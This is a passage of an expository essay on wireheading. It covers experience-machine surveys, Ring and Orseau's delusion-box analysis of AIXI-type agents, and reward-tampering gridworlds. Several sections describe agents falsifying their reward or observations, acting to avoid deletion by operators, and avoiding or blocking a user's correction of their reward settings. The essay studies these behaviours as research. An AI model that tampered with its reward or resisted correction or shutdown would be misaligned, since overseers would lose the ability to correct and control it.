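Suppose a writer wants to produce a great novel. Before she enters the machine, she can foresee that she would write nothing there, although she would feel sure that she had. Her present goal gives her a reason to refuse, even if she would be content afterwards. A writer who wants only the feeling of having written a great novel has no such reason, because the machine is the most reliable way to get that feeling.

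Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply this contrast to artificial agents. In a footnote, they write that a reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to maximise its reward, would enter the experience machine, but a utility agent would not. The reinforcement-learning agent values an action by multiplying each reward it might observe by its probability and adding up the results. The utility agent does the same with the utility of each state of the world that the action might lead to, and its calculation does not include reward.

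Suppose the writer has a 30% chance of producing a great novel if she stays outside, while the machine is certain to make her feel that she has succeeded. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent that counts the feeling of success as its reward would enter, because it expects 1 inside and only 0.3 outside. If the agent instead assigns utility to the novel itself, the machine is worth 0 and it would stay outside. A more convincing machine would not change this second agent's choice, because it would still produce no novel.

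However, a utility agent that cared only about how its life felt would also enter the machine. The choice depends on whether the agent's goals are about the world, and surveys can provide some evidence of whether people's are.

### Refusing to enter and refusing to leave

Nozick assumed that most people would refuse, but he did not test this. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality.

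Three years earlier, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, had reversed the question. He asked participants to imagine a visitor telling them that scientists had mistakenly plugged them into an experience machine meant for someone else, and that a computer program had generated their whole life so far. They could return to their real life, or stay and forget the conversation.

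The three groups of 24 students differed in what they were told about their real life. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those told nothing about it wanted to leave the machine, compared with 50% of those told they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco and 13% of those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison. The difference between 54% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13% as the share choosing reality in the reversed scenario, without mentioning that this was the prison version. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, describes a follow-up in which students were told only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% chose to stay.

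De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On this view, people are reluctant to give up the life they have had, whether real or virtual, so their refusal to enter Nozick's machine does not show that they value reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

The reversed question has its own bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Leaving it also means losing everyone the person has ever known. The philosopher Basil Smith thought this loss could explain much of the result. In his own survey of a broader group of people in two countries, 71% chose to stay when the question stressed that they would have to start life anew if they left.

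Reluctance to leave a simulated life supports the retreat argument much less than a desire to enter one would. People who have spent their whole lives in a machine formed all their attachments there, and they may choose to remain because they are loyal to the people they know, even after learning that those people are simulated. The argument's third premise concerns an agent that starts outside, with whatever goals it has there, and chooses to go in. Reluctance to leave is more relevant to the fourth premise, because an agent that entered for some other reason might never come out.

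### How much of the refusal survives

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must choose between the machine and reality for the rest of his life, and will not remember choosing. Participants had to say which was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55% of roughly 80 students chose the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine.

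Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides this difference of about 40 percentage points into three parts. Rewriting Nozick's scenario to reduce irrelevant factors, such as doubts about whether the machine would work, accounts for 16 points. Choosing for a stranger accounts for 12, and giving the stranger his half-and-half history accounts for the other 12. In an earlier round in 2011, that history raised the share choosing the machine from 48% of 93 students to 60% of 124, an increase that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

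Only the last step deals with the status quo directly, and part of its effect may come from telling participants that Boris was happier in the machine. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias could account for as much as 24 of the 40 points. Still, 45% of participants, a little over half of the original 84%, chose reality for Boris, although his life there would be much less enjoyable.

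Choosing for a stranger may also remove a legitimate reason to refuse. People who refuse for themselves may be thinking of a book they want to finish or a friendship they want to keep, but Weijers did not tell his participants what Boris wanted from life.

In his later surveys, Weijers again asked people about themselves. He offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine where life would be far more enjoyable and free of health problems, and 42% said they should accept. The share rose to 68% among another 101 who were told that all their family and friends had already accepted places in separate machines. These participants would have no real contact with their families even if they declined, while the machine would provide improved imitations. Much of what people value in reality therefore seems to be the particular people in it. Participants who were interested in virtual reality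 or had recently felt depressed were more likely to enter, but Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance.

In the surveys above, the machine was more enjoyable than reality, so a person could value both pleasure and reality and still choose the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) removed this advantage by using a story in which a character, Boris, would be equally happy either way. Of 81 participants, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant, contrary to the story.

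The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study seriously flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. However, Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is the freebie problem (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018): when people lose nothing by choosing reality, even a slight suspicion that it matters is enough to decide their choice. The result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it does not show how much pleasure they would sacrifice for it.

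### A pill in place of a machine

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with less drastic offers. They found that 29% of participants would enter a machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their general functioning.

Pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes, which may explain part of the increase. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that the experience pill presents a different choice, because it changes how people feel without changing their perception of the world. That makes the comparison a poor test of status quo bias, but the increase fits the idea that people have goals beyond their own experiences, since someone who takes the pill can still finish a novel or bring up a child.

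In 2021, Kelly Inglis described a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future.

### Which kind of agent people resemble

An agent that wanted only pleasant experiences would enter Nozick's machine and see no difference between Boris's two equally happy lives. Most people declined to enter and did see a difference. An agent that cared only about living in reality would leave de Brigard's machine even for a prison cell, but only three of 24 students would do so. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and contact with reality, and that enough pleasure can outweigh the contact. Such people fit Everitt and Hutter's utility agent if its utility function includes terms for its own experiences and for the world. They would accept some machines and refuse others, depending on how pleasant the machine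 was and what they would leave behind, whereas the retreat argument requires every sufficiently capable agent to accept.

The surveys may understate how often people would refuse in practice. Nozick and Weijers told people to disregard their responsibilities to others, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for the person choosing. But the retreat argument is about what an agent would do given all its goals, which for people can include meeting those responsibilities.

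Many participants did not follow the instructions. In Weijers's test of the original scenario, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, and some who refused said they had responsibilities to others. In 2018, Guido Löhr found similar lapses among 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople who chose reality. One philosopher replied, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Such an answer spoils the data for a test of hedonism, but it is among the most useful for the retreat argument, because the person kept a goal about the world even when told to set it aside. Answers based on doubts that the machine would work don't help with either question.

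Smith objects that people filling in a questionnaire cannot put themselves in the position of someone facing the real decision. They also cannot know how an hour inside the machine would change them. Portenoy's patient asked her family to limit her access to her stimulator and then demanded it back, so a sincere refusal may not last once stimulation begins.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that even refusals to enter the machine come from a desire for pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. But a desire shaped by pleasure isn't necessarily a desire for pleasure. Parents may have come to love their children partly because they enjoyed being with them. They can still want their children to be safe, and refuse a machine that would only make them believe their children were safe.

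## The delusion box: ideal agents that can rewrite what they observe

A theorist can write down exactly what an artificial agent maximises and work out whether it would take a shortcut. Ring and Orseau did this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) for four idealised agents that can rewrite their own observations. They concluded that three of the four would deceive themselves, which supports the retreat argument. They also concluded that a reward-maximising agent that the world can destroy would act as if survival were its only aim, which fits that argument much less well.

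### Choosing an action by considering every possible world

The four agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses them all to predict what each course of action would bring. It then takes the first step of the best course. No real computer could finish this calculation.

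Hutter accordingly called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The theory is still used to describe the limit of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report co-authored by Hutter and Orseau, places "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. An argument about every sufficiently capable agent should therefore hold for such agents.

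The agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action *a*, the environment sends back an observation *o*, and the record of everything exchanged so far is the history, *h*. Three lines determine the next action:

- next action = the *a* with the highest v(*ha*)
- v(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) × v(*hao*)
- v(*h*) = w(*t*, |*h*|) × u(*h*) + maxₐ v(*ha*)

Here *ha* is the history followed by an action, and *hao* is *ha* followed by an observation. In the first line, the agent picks the action with the highest value. The second line gives that value as an average over everything the agent might observe next, weighted by the probability ρ of each observation. The third line gives the value of a history as its utility u multiplied by a weight w, plus the value of the best next action. The weight depends on the present time *t* and the length of the imagined history, and sets how much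 each future step counts.

Suppose the chess program's utility depends only on its next game, and a win has a utility of 1. If it estimates a 70% chance of winning with one opening and a 40% chance with another, the openings are worth 0.7 and 0.4, so it plays the first. If it had more games to play, it would make the same calculation for every sequence of openings and results.

The probabilities come from the agent's starting beliefs about which program is running the world. In AIXI, a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. Ring and Orseau also allow other starting beliefs. Their four agents differ only in the utility function u and the weight w.

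### A device between the agent and the world

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world in the ordinary sense, and a delusion box, a hypothetical device that runs a program on each observation before the agent receives it. Each action consists of a program *d* for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The inner environment responds with an observation *oᵉ*, and the agent receives *o* = *d*(*oᵉ*). At the start, the box runs a program that leaves observations unchanged.

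Suppose the chess program loses a game, and the inner environment returns the final position with a reward of 0. If the box changes only the reward, to 1, the agent sees a lost position with a winning reward. A different program could show it checkmate instead. Because the agent can send a new program at every step, it could even discard what the inner environment sends and show itself a simulated world, as the agents do in *The shape of heaven*.

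The agent does not know at first that its actions have two components or that there is a box, and must learn this by exploring. The box works perfectly and uses no resources, and the inner environment cannot interfere with the box's program. To the agent, the box and the inner environment together are another environment that a program could describe, so the equations above need no change.

### When the reward-maximiser uses the box

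The reward-maximiser, which Ring and Orseau call the reinforcement-learning agent, receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Its utility u(*h*) is the latest reward. The weight w is 1 for each of the next *m* steps and 0 after that, so the agent maximises its total reward over those *m* steps.

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to a box existing, and let r be its average reward per step when it leaves the box alone. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Trying to use the box therefore has an expected reward of at least P per step.

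If the agent does not use the box, it gets r in a world that has one. In a world without a box, it gets 1 at best. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent is certain to use the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Moving the terms in P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is about 0.53 for an agent with an average reward of 0.1, 0.67 for an average of 0.5, and 0.91 for an average of 0.9. An agent that already does well has less to gain from the box, so it has to be more confident that the box exists.

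The formula gives the latest point at which the agent will switch, because it rests on the assumptions least favourable to the box. Suppose instead that the agent would average r honestly whether or not a box exists, and that a failed attempt earns nothing. The expected reward is then P from using the box and r from honest work, so the agent switches once P exceeds r. With an average reward of 0.1, a probability just over 0.1 would be enough, compared with 0.53 under the formula. If the agent could try the box without interrupting its ordinary work, any probability above zero would be enough.

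The cap on rewards also matters. The earlier chess program had reason to attack its counter even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, because the counter could hold more than four billion. Ring and Orseau's agent can never get more than 1 per step, so such a small chance is worth much less to it.

### Goals and predictions that depend on observations

The goal-seeker has no reward signal. Its utility is 1 when it achieves its goal, which it can do only once, and 0 at every other time. The weight on utility halves with each step, so success after *n* steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ, and the agent prefers to succeed quickly.

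This agent also uses the box, because its utility function depends only on observations. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to achieve the goal without the box, but a sequence of three observations would satisfy the utility function. Achieving the goal without the box is worth 2⁻¹⁰. Programming the box to produce the three observations is worth at least P × 2⁻³, so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. If achieving the goal without the box also took only three steps, this calculation would give the agent no reason to use the box.

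Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward thus does not protect it if the goal is about what it sees. Everitt and Hutter's utility agent would refuse the experience machine because it assigns utility to states of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) responds to Ring and Orseau in a similar way, by calculating utility from the agent's learned model of its environment.

The prediction-seeker gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and has the same fixed horizon as the reward-maximiser. It can do very well by programming the box to output the same thing forever. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do this because it will discover that it can make its observations predictable long before it can predict the real ones. A predictor of this type makes about −log₂ ρ(*q*) errors before it has learned an environment *q*, so environments with a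 lower starting probability take longer to learn. If all the environments with a box have a combined starting probability of 1/16, the agent needs about four errors to become convinced that it has a box. If its actual environment has a starting probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it needs about a thousand to learn that environment in detail.

The reward-maximiser needs to falsify only one number, its reward, and can still receive the rest of each observation. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and learn about the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they blind themselves. This difference matters to whether an agent would withdraw from the world, because an agent that can still see the world can also respond to it.

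### The agent that looks past the box

The knowledge-seeker has the utility function u(*h*) = −ρ(*h*), and counts it only at the step *m* steps in the future. It does best with a history it initially considered very unlikely, because such a history rules out most of the programs that might be running the world.

Using the box is a poor way to rule out possible environments. If the agent looks only at the output of programs it wrote itself, every environment that contains a box remains possible, because they would all have produced the same output. To narrow them down, the agent has to observe the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which knows its environment from the start, will not consistently use the box. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

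A source of random noise could weaken this conclusion, because every random observation is unlikely. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. If they could, the agent might use the box to see unlikely observations indefinitely. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also notes that noise can distract agents that seek unpredictable observations.

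Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, demonstrated the problem with software that runs small approximations of AIXI-type agents in a web browser. The agents moved around a gridworld, a maze of square tiles, in which one tile produced random observations. Two agents that sought improbable observations, one with a utility function much like Ring and Orseau's, stayed at that tile and stopped exploring. A third agent, whose utility was the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it was in, explored normally because it had nothing to learn from the random observations, however surprising they were.

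Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for general AI, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended. It is also a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently capable agent would retreat into a self-made environment, because it always has a reason to keep investigating the world. Behaving as designed would not make it safe, because its utility function gives no weight to how its experiments affect anyone else.

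### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as standing outside its environment, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. Real computers are part of their environment, and people can turn them off.

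Ring and Orseau therefore built a second model, in which the agent's code is part of the inner environment. The environment can read, change or delete the code, while an infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever code is there. The agent can also rewrite itself, because each action now includes a description of the agent that will act next.

For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

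They then considered a simple case in which only two programs can occupy the agent's place, the reward-maximiser and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The reward-maximiser can still see the true reward next to the falsified one, so it loses no information by using the box.

As long as its code is intact, the optimal reward-maximiser makes the box display a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the displayed reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is also when the survival agent has a utility of 1. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they agree on the value of each plan and choose the same actions.

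Suppose the agent looks 100 steps ahead, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will delete it after step 50. Its expected reward is 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95, and an action that removed the risk would raise this to 100. The agent would lose no reward by taking that action, because the box displays a 1 whatever happens in the inner environment. A chess program without the box would have to take time away from playing to protect itself, whereas the agent with the box can use every ordinary action for self-protection.

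The retreat argument's fourth premise is that an agent that has set its own reward needs little from the world. Ring and Orseau's result shows that this depends on the threats the agent faces. It has no further use for the world if nothing can alter its code. But if people can switch it off, they matter to it as much as its reward does, because switching it off ends the reward, and it stays well informed about them.

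The goal-seeker faces a harder choice, since it has to blind itself to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first seek a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it might pursue its goal without the box, unless that were more dangerous. The prediction-seeker has a similar dilemma, because learning about approaching danger is likely to involve wrong predictions. The knowledge-seeker also tries to stay intact so that it can keep learning, but Ring and Orseau argue that it does not become a mere survival agent, since survival alone teaches it nothing.

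### Survival does not always mean conflict

An agent that maximises its chance of survival may still be passive. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action deletes the agent for a single step and then restores it. After some experience with this action, the survival agent never tries it again, even if it has since become harmless. The agent may therefore settle into a simple routine and miss information it needs, and in some environments the safest routine might be to do almost nothing.

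The horizon also limits the agent's precautions. With *m* set to 100, a shutdown 200 steps away does not affect the agent's choices, although it will enter the agent's calculations later if nothing changes. An agent with a longer horizon would have reason to prepare earlier.

The survival result also depends on the range of possible rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death for an AIXI-type agent as receiving no more observations. They prove that the agent makes the same choices as it would if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore seeks death if all rewards are negative, but if all rewards are zero or above, it avoids certain death as long as another action has a higher expected reward.

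Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the agent's behavior here because death still counts as 0. Normally it would change nothing, since every plan of the same length would lose the same amount. Suppose an agent with a delusion box has rewards from −1 to 0. The best reward the box can display is 0, which is no better than death, so the agent has no reason to protect itself. If the highest possible reward were −0.1, it would prefer death to the box. Ring and Orseau's agent tries to survive because its rewards run from 0 to 1 and its replacement makes the box output 0.

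Martin and colleagues found that the longer AIXI survives, the lower it estimates its risk of death on its present course, and that this estimate falls towards zero whatever the true risk is. It may still expect other courses of action to be deadly. A learning agent could therefore ignore a danger that the optimal agent would guard against, while still avoiding anything new.

### What Ring and Orseau proved and what they assumed

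Ring and Orseau call their seven results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs where they can. Hibbard notes that the arguments about the box are written formally but are not complete proofs. He adds that they do not rely on AIXI's particular way of assigning probabilities, so they cover a wider class of agents.

The threshold follows by ordinary algebra from the values used to derive it, so it holds if they do. The survival equivalence has a short proof, but it covers only the case with two possible programs and an optimal agent that knows its environment in advance. Ring and Orseau also say that a learning agent should come to behave the same way, and that real reward-maximisers could do so "under reasonable circumstances". Both extensions are plausible, but neither has been proved.

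The model also assumes the first premise of the retreat argument, that the agent pursues a quantity recorded in or near itself. The reward-maximiser values future reward because Ring and Orseau define its utility that way. They work out what such an agent would do, but leave open whether training a real system would produce one.

The agent is also idealised as having unlimited computation, so it can work out the consequences of every program it might send to the box and find the best one without trial and error. A real system with access to its own reward mechanism might fail to understand it, or might damage it while trying to change it.

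Finally, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that there is a box. AIXI may not explore that much. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), it does not in general explore enough to reach the best long-run performance, and bad starting beliefs can make it perform poorly forever. In one of the AIXIjs demonstrations, the agent starts out nearly certain that the neighbouring tiles are traps. It loses 1 point per step by waiting and would lose 5 by entering a trap, so it stays in its corner for the whole run and never learns that there are no traps. An agent with similar beliefs about a delusion box would avoid it because it expected a penalty, not because it was committed to its task.

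### A tile that grants unlimited reward

AIXIjs also includes a demonstration of wireheading. The agent starts in a gridworld with a hidden dispenser that sometimes gives a reward when the agent stands on it. In the standard set-up that Aslanides and colleagues describe, this reward is 100 points, and the agent loses 1 point for each step onto an empty tile. A blue tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later observation comes with the largest reward the software can safely represent, about 10¹⁶, which is 100 trillion times the dispenser's reward.

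The agent can plan six steps ahead. At first it searches for the dispenser as usual, but once the blue tile is within six steps, it heads straight there. After it arrives, every action earns the maximum reward, and it stops seeking the dispenser.

This demonstration was the only earlier experimental test of wireheading theories that Majha, Sarkar and Zagami knew of when they wrote *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019). They added three more kinds of tile. One rewrote the reward function so that every position earned the maximum. The other two made the agent observe reward dispensers everywhere, either by replacing its observations or by changing the process that produced them. The agents used these shortcuts too, in grids from 7 to 20 tiles wide. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the shortcuts, but they used them consistently when allowed to plan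 far enough ahead.

These demonstrations illustrate the theory but do not test it. The programmers gave the agent an accurate model of the gridworld in which only the dispenser's location was unknown, so it did not have to discover what the blue tile did. They also programmed it to choose the plan it expected to yield the most reward, then offered it a reward trillions of times larger than any other. If it had avoided the tile, the most likely explanation would have been a bug or a planner that did not look far enough ahead. A real test would need an agent whose objective was in doubt, or one that had to work out how its reward could be changed.

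The dependence on planning supports the idea that more capable agents are better at finding shortcuts. The agent's loss of interest in the dispenser is much weaker evidence about withdrawal. Nothing in the gridworld can undo the change to its sensors or switch the agent off, so it has no reason to prefer one action over another.

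## Rocks and diamonds: agents that judge a change of goal by the goal they have

The agent in the AIXIjs demonstration headed for the blue tile because its programmers had designed it to choose whichever plan brought the most reward, whatever the source. The standard reply to the retreat argument is that a capable agent may choose its plans differently. If it ranks possible futures by its current goal, a future in which it has swapped that goal for an easier one will usually count as a failure.

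### The chess machine and the pill

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) applies this reasoning to his chess machine. He compares a machine that edits its own win count to a rat hitting its lever or an alcoholic taking a drink, and argues that a machine whose goal is to win games has no reason to edit the count.

A machine whose goal is to win games would, for the same reason, reject a change to its utility function that made every position count as a win. It can foresee that it would then stop trying to win, which is a bad outcome by its present utility function. Omohundro (2008) concludes in *The basic AI drives* that almost all systems will protect both their utility functions and the systems that measure their utility.

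Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make a peaceful man want to kill people. The man might be content after taking it, but he refuses because he predicts that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. Yudkowsky also writes, in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, that he would not enter a simulated world like *Star Trek*'s holodeck, even if he could take a pill to forget he was in it.

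Hibbard gives a similar explanation of why he is not a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and he values both now. The argument covers only choices an agent makes in advance, with a correct idea of the result, so it does not cover someone who has already taken the drug, or a rat that presses a lever before it can know what the lever does.

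### Two ways to score the same plan

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) formalize this reply with a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area times the value of a diamond, plus the number of rocks there times the value of a rock. Each value is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, so the correct values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But each value has its own tile on the grid, and the agent can change its reward function by standing on a tile, which flips the sign of that value.

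An agent planning at step *k* could add up its future rewards in either of two ways:

- by the prices installed at each later step: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- by the prices installed now: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state of the world at a future step *t*, Θₜ is the pair of reward weights in force at that step, and R computes the reward from a state and a pair of weights. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent uses the first sum. Everitt and colleagues trace the second sum to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

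A simplified example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the prices are correct, the agent has ten steps left, and each object earns its price once, on delivery. The agent can deliver either one diamond or three rocks per step. Changing the price of rocks from −1 to +1 takes two steps, which leaves eight for delivering rocks.

| Plan | Objects delivered | Total by later prices | Total by present prices |
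|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the prices alone | 10 diamonds | 10 | 10 |
| Flip the price of rocks | 24 rocks | 24 | −24 |

Both agents predict the same outcome if they flip the price. The agent that uses later prices calculates a gain of 14 and flips it, while the agent that uses present prices values the 24 rocks at −1 each and gathers diamonds instead.

The two agents also respond differently to an increase in skill. If flipping the price took seven steps, only three would remain for rocks. An agent using later prices would then get 9 from tampering and 10 from honest work, so it would leave the price alone until it found a faster way to change it. For an agent using present prices, a faster method makes tampering worse, because it leaves more time to deliver unwanted rocks. Its total from tampering falls from −9 when the flip takes seven steps to −24 when it takes two. The retreat argument's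 assumption that greater capability makes wireheading more attractive therefore holds only for the agent using later prices.

Tomasik (2014) suggests that the difference is whether an agent evaluates utility before or after it acts, though he calls this a crude summary. Both agents in the example calculate before acting, but they apply different reward functions to the future they predict.

### An agent that protects the wrong goal

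In the gridworld that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the reward settings are wrong at the start, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. A user on another tile corrects both settings if the agent passes. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does best by changing both settings to +1 and collecting everything.

An agent that judges outcomes by current prices, and foresees how new prices would change its later behaviour, avoids the price tiles. It also avoids the user, because a correction would make it stop gathering rocks. It doesn't wirehead, but it does the opposite of what its designers wanted.

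Everitt and colleagues describe a second kind of agent that also uses present prices but plans as if it would always pursue its present goal. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes the user, receives the correct prices and gathers diamonds.

The simplified example shows why the two agents treat the user differently. Suppose the prices are correct, but the user will raise the price of rocks to +1 after the first step unless the agent spends that step preventing it. An agent that foresees its own change of behaviour expects nine diamonds, worth 9 in total, if it intervenes. If it doesn't, it expects one diamond followed by 27 rocks, worth −26 in total at present prices, so it intervenes. An agent that ignores the change in its behaviour expects nine diamonds if it intervenes and ten if it doesn't, so it lets the user change the price and then gathers rocks.

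The second agent is easier to correct, but it does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that common learning algorithms may differ in this way too. Some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may protect the reward function. Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available action would follow, may ignore changes to it.

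The claim that a foresighted agent would want only to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, carry no information about how the world will change, and score states of the world without regard to what the reward function will be later.

Omohundro's lecture lists three exceptions, each of which breaks one of these assumptions. If an agent's utility were the amount of time its stored utility function was set to zero, it would rewrite that function at once. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge and lets its rivals know, to deter them from harming it. In all three cases the agent changes its goal because its present goal favours the change,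 and none resembles a retreat into easy reward.

Hibbard proved a related result for agents that can replace their whole policy. He assumed that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent replaces its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these conditions, the agent never replaces its policy. A new policy could be better only by making a better choice at some later step, and the original policy already makes the best choice at every step, as judged by the same utility function.

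These results describe agents that plan perfectly by a stated rule. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to turn the rule into practical learning algorithms and to test whether trained agents follow it.

### Pictures of diamonds

An agent that leaves the reward values of rocks and diamonds unchanged can still falsify the input to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a second gridworld, where the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles. The reward is the number of diamonds that the camera shows in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a false diamond to the image, which stays in place as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to the lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four parts of the image with false diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

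An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can still choose fake diamonds over real ones. If that function gives the same reward for a picture of a diamond as for a diamond, a plan to tape up pictures scores well. A convincing simulation of a room full of diamonds would score well for the same reason. The delusion box works the same way.

An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has somewhat less incentive to cover the lens, because it may lose information it needs to earn more reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see.

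A reward function could depend on the agent's whole history and reward only one approved sequence of actions. In the gridworld, the agent would have to go up one tile, go right one tile and stop. This would prevent the trick with the pictures, but anyone who could write down the right actions in advance could program them directly. A useful reward function has to reward success even when the agent achieves it in a way nobody planned.

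### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's solution is to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first uses its past actions and observations to infer what the world is like, then applies its utility function to the inferred world. A falsified observation improves the score only if it also misleads the agent about the world, and an agent that falsifies its own observations knows not to trust them. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

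In one of his two worked examples, the world contains a true-or-false variable that takes a random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. It can also replace its observation of the variable with anything it likes, which gives it a simple delusion box.

Hibbard's agent gets utility for matching the variable itself, as its model represents it. With the display unaltered, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it altered the display, it would lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it leaves the display alone. An agent whose utility depended on the observation could make the display match its guess every time and average 1.

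In this example, the agent keeps observing because the world is partly random and its knowledge goes out of date. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would gain nothing from further observation. Such an agent would still have no reason to deceive itself. He offers the examples as demonstrations and does not prove that every agent of this kind avoids self-delusion.

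The approach also requires the utility function to match something in the agent's model. A designer who writes "John Smith is healthy" into a utility function has to provide enough detail, perhaps photographs and an address, for the agent to find John Smith and his health in the model it builds. If nothing matches, the agent may fail or keep searching.

Everitt and colleagues also found that if an agent represents its beliefs as a list of numbers, retraining can change what the numbers mean. Under one model the pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean 90% confidence that the world is in the first of two states, and under another, 90% confidence that it is in the second. A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. The agent can avoid this by evaluating plans with its present model as well as its present reward function.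 The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets.

If an agent's goal depends on what people want, the agent could meet it by changing what they want. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time by the values people have at another. An agent that used people's present values to judge a later world would gain nothing by persuading them to be satisfied with less.

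### Reward as evidence about the goal

Model-based utility requires someone to write down what the agent should want. Everitt and Hutter tried to avoid this with value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent starts with a list of possible functions and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities each time it receives a reward.

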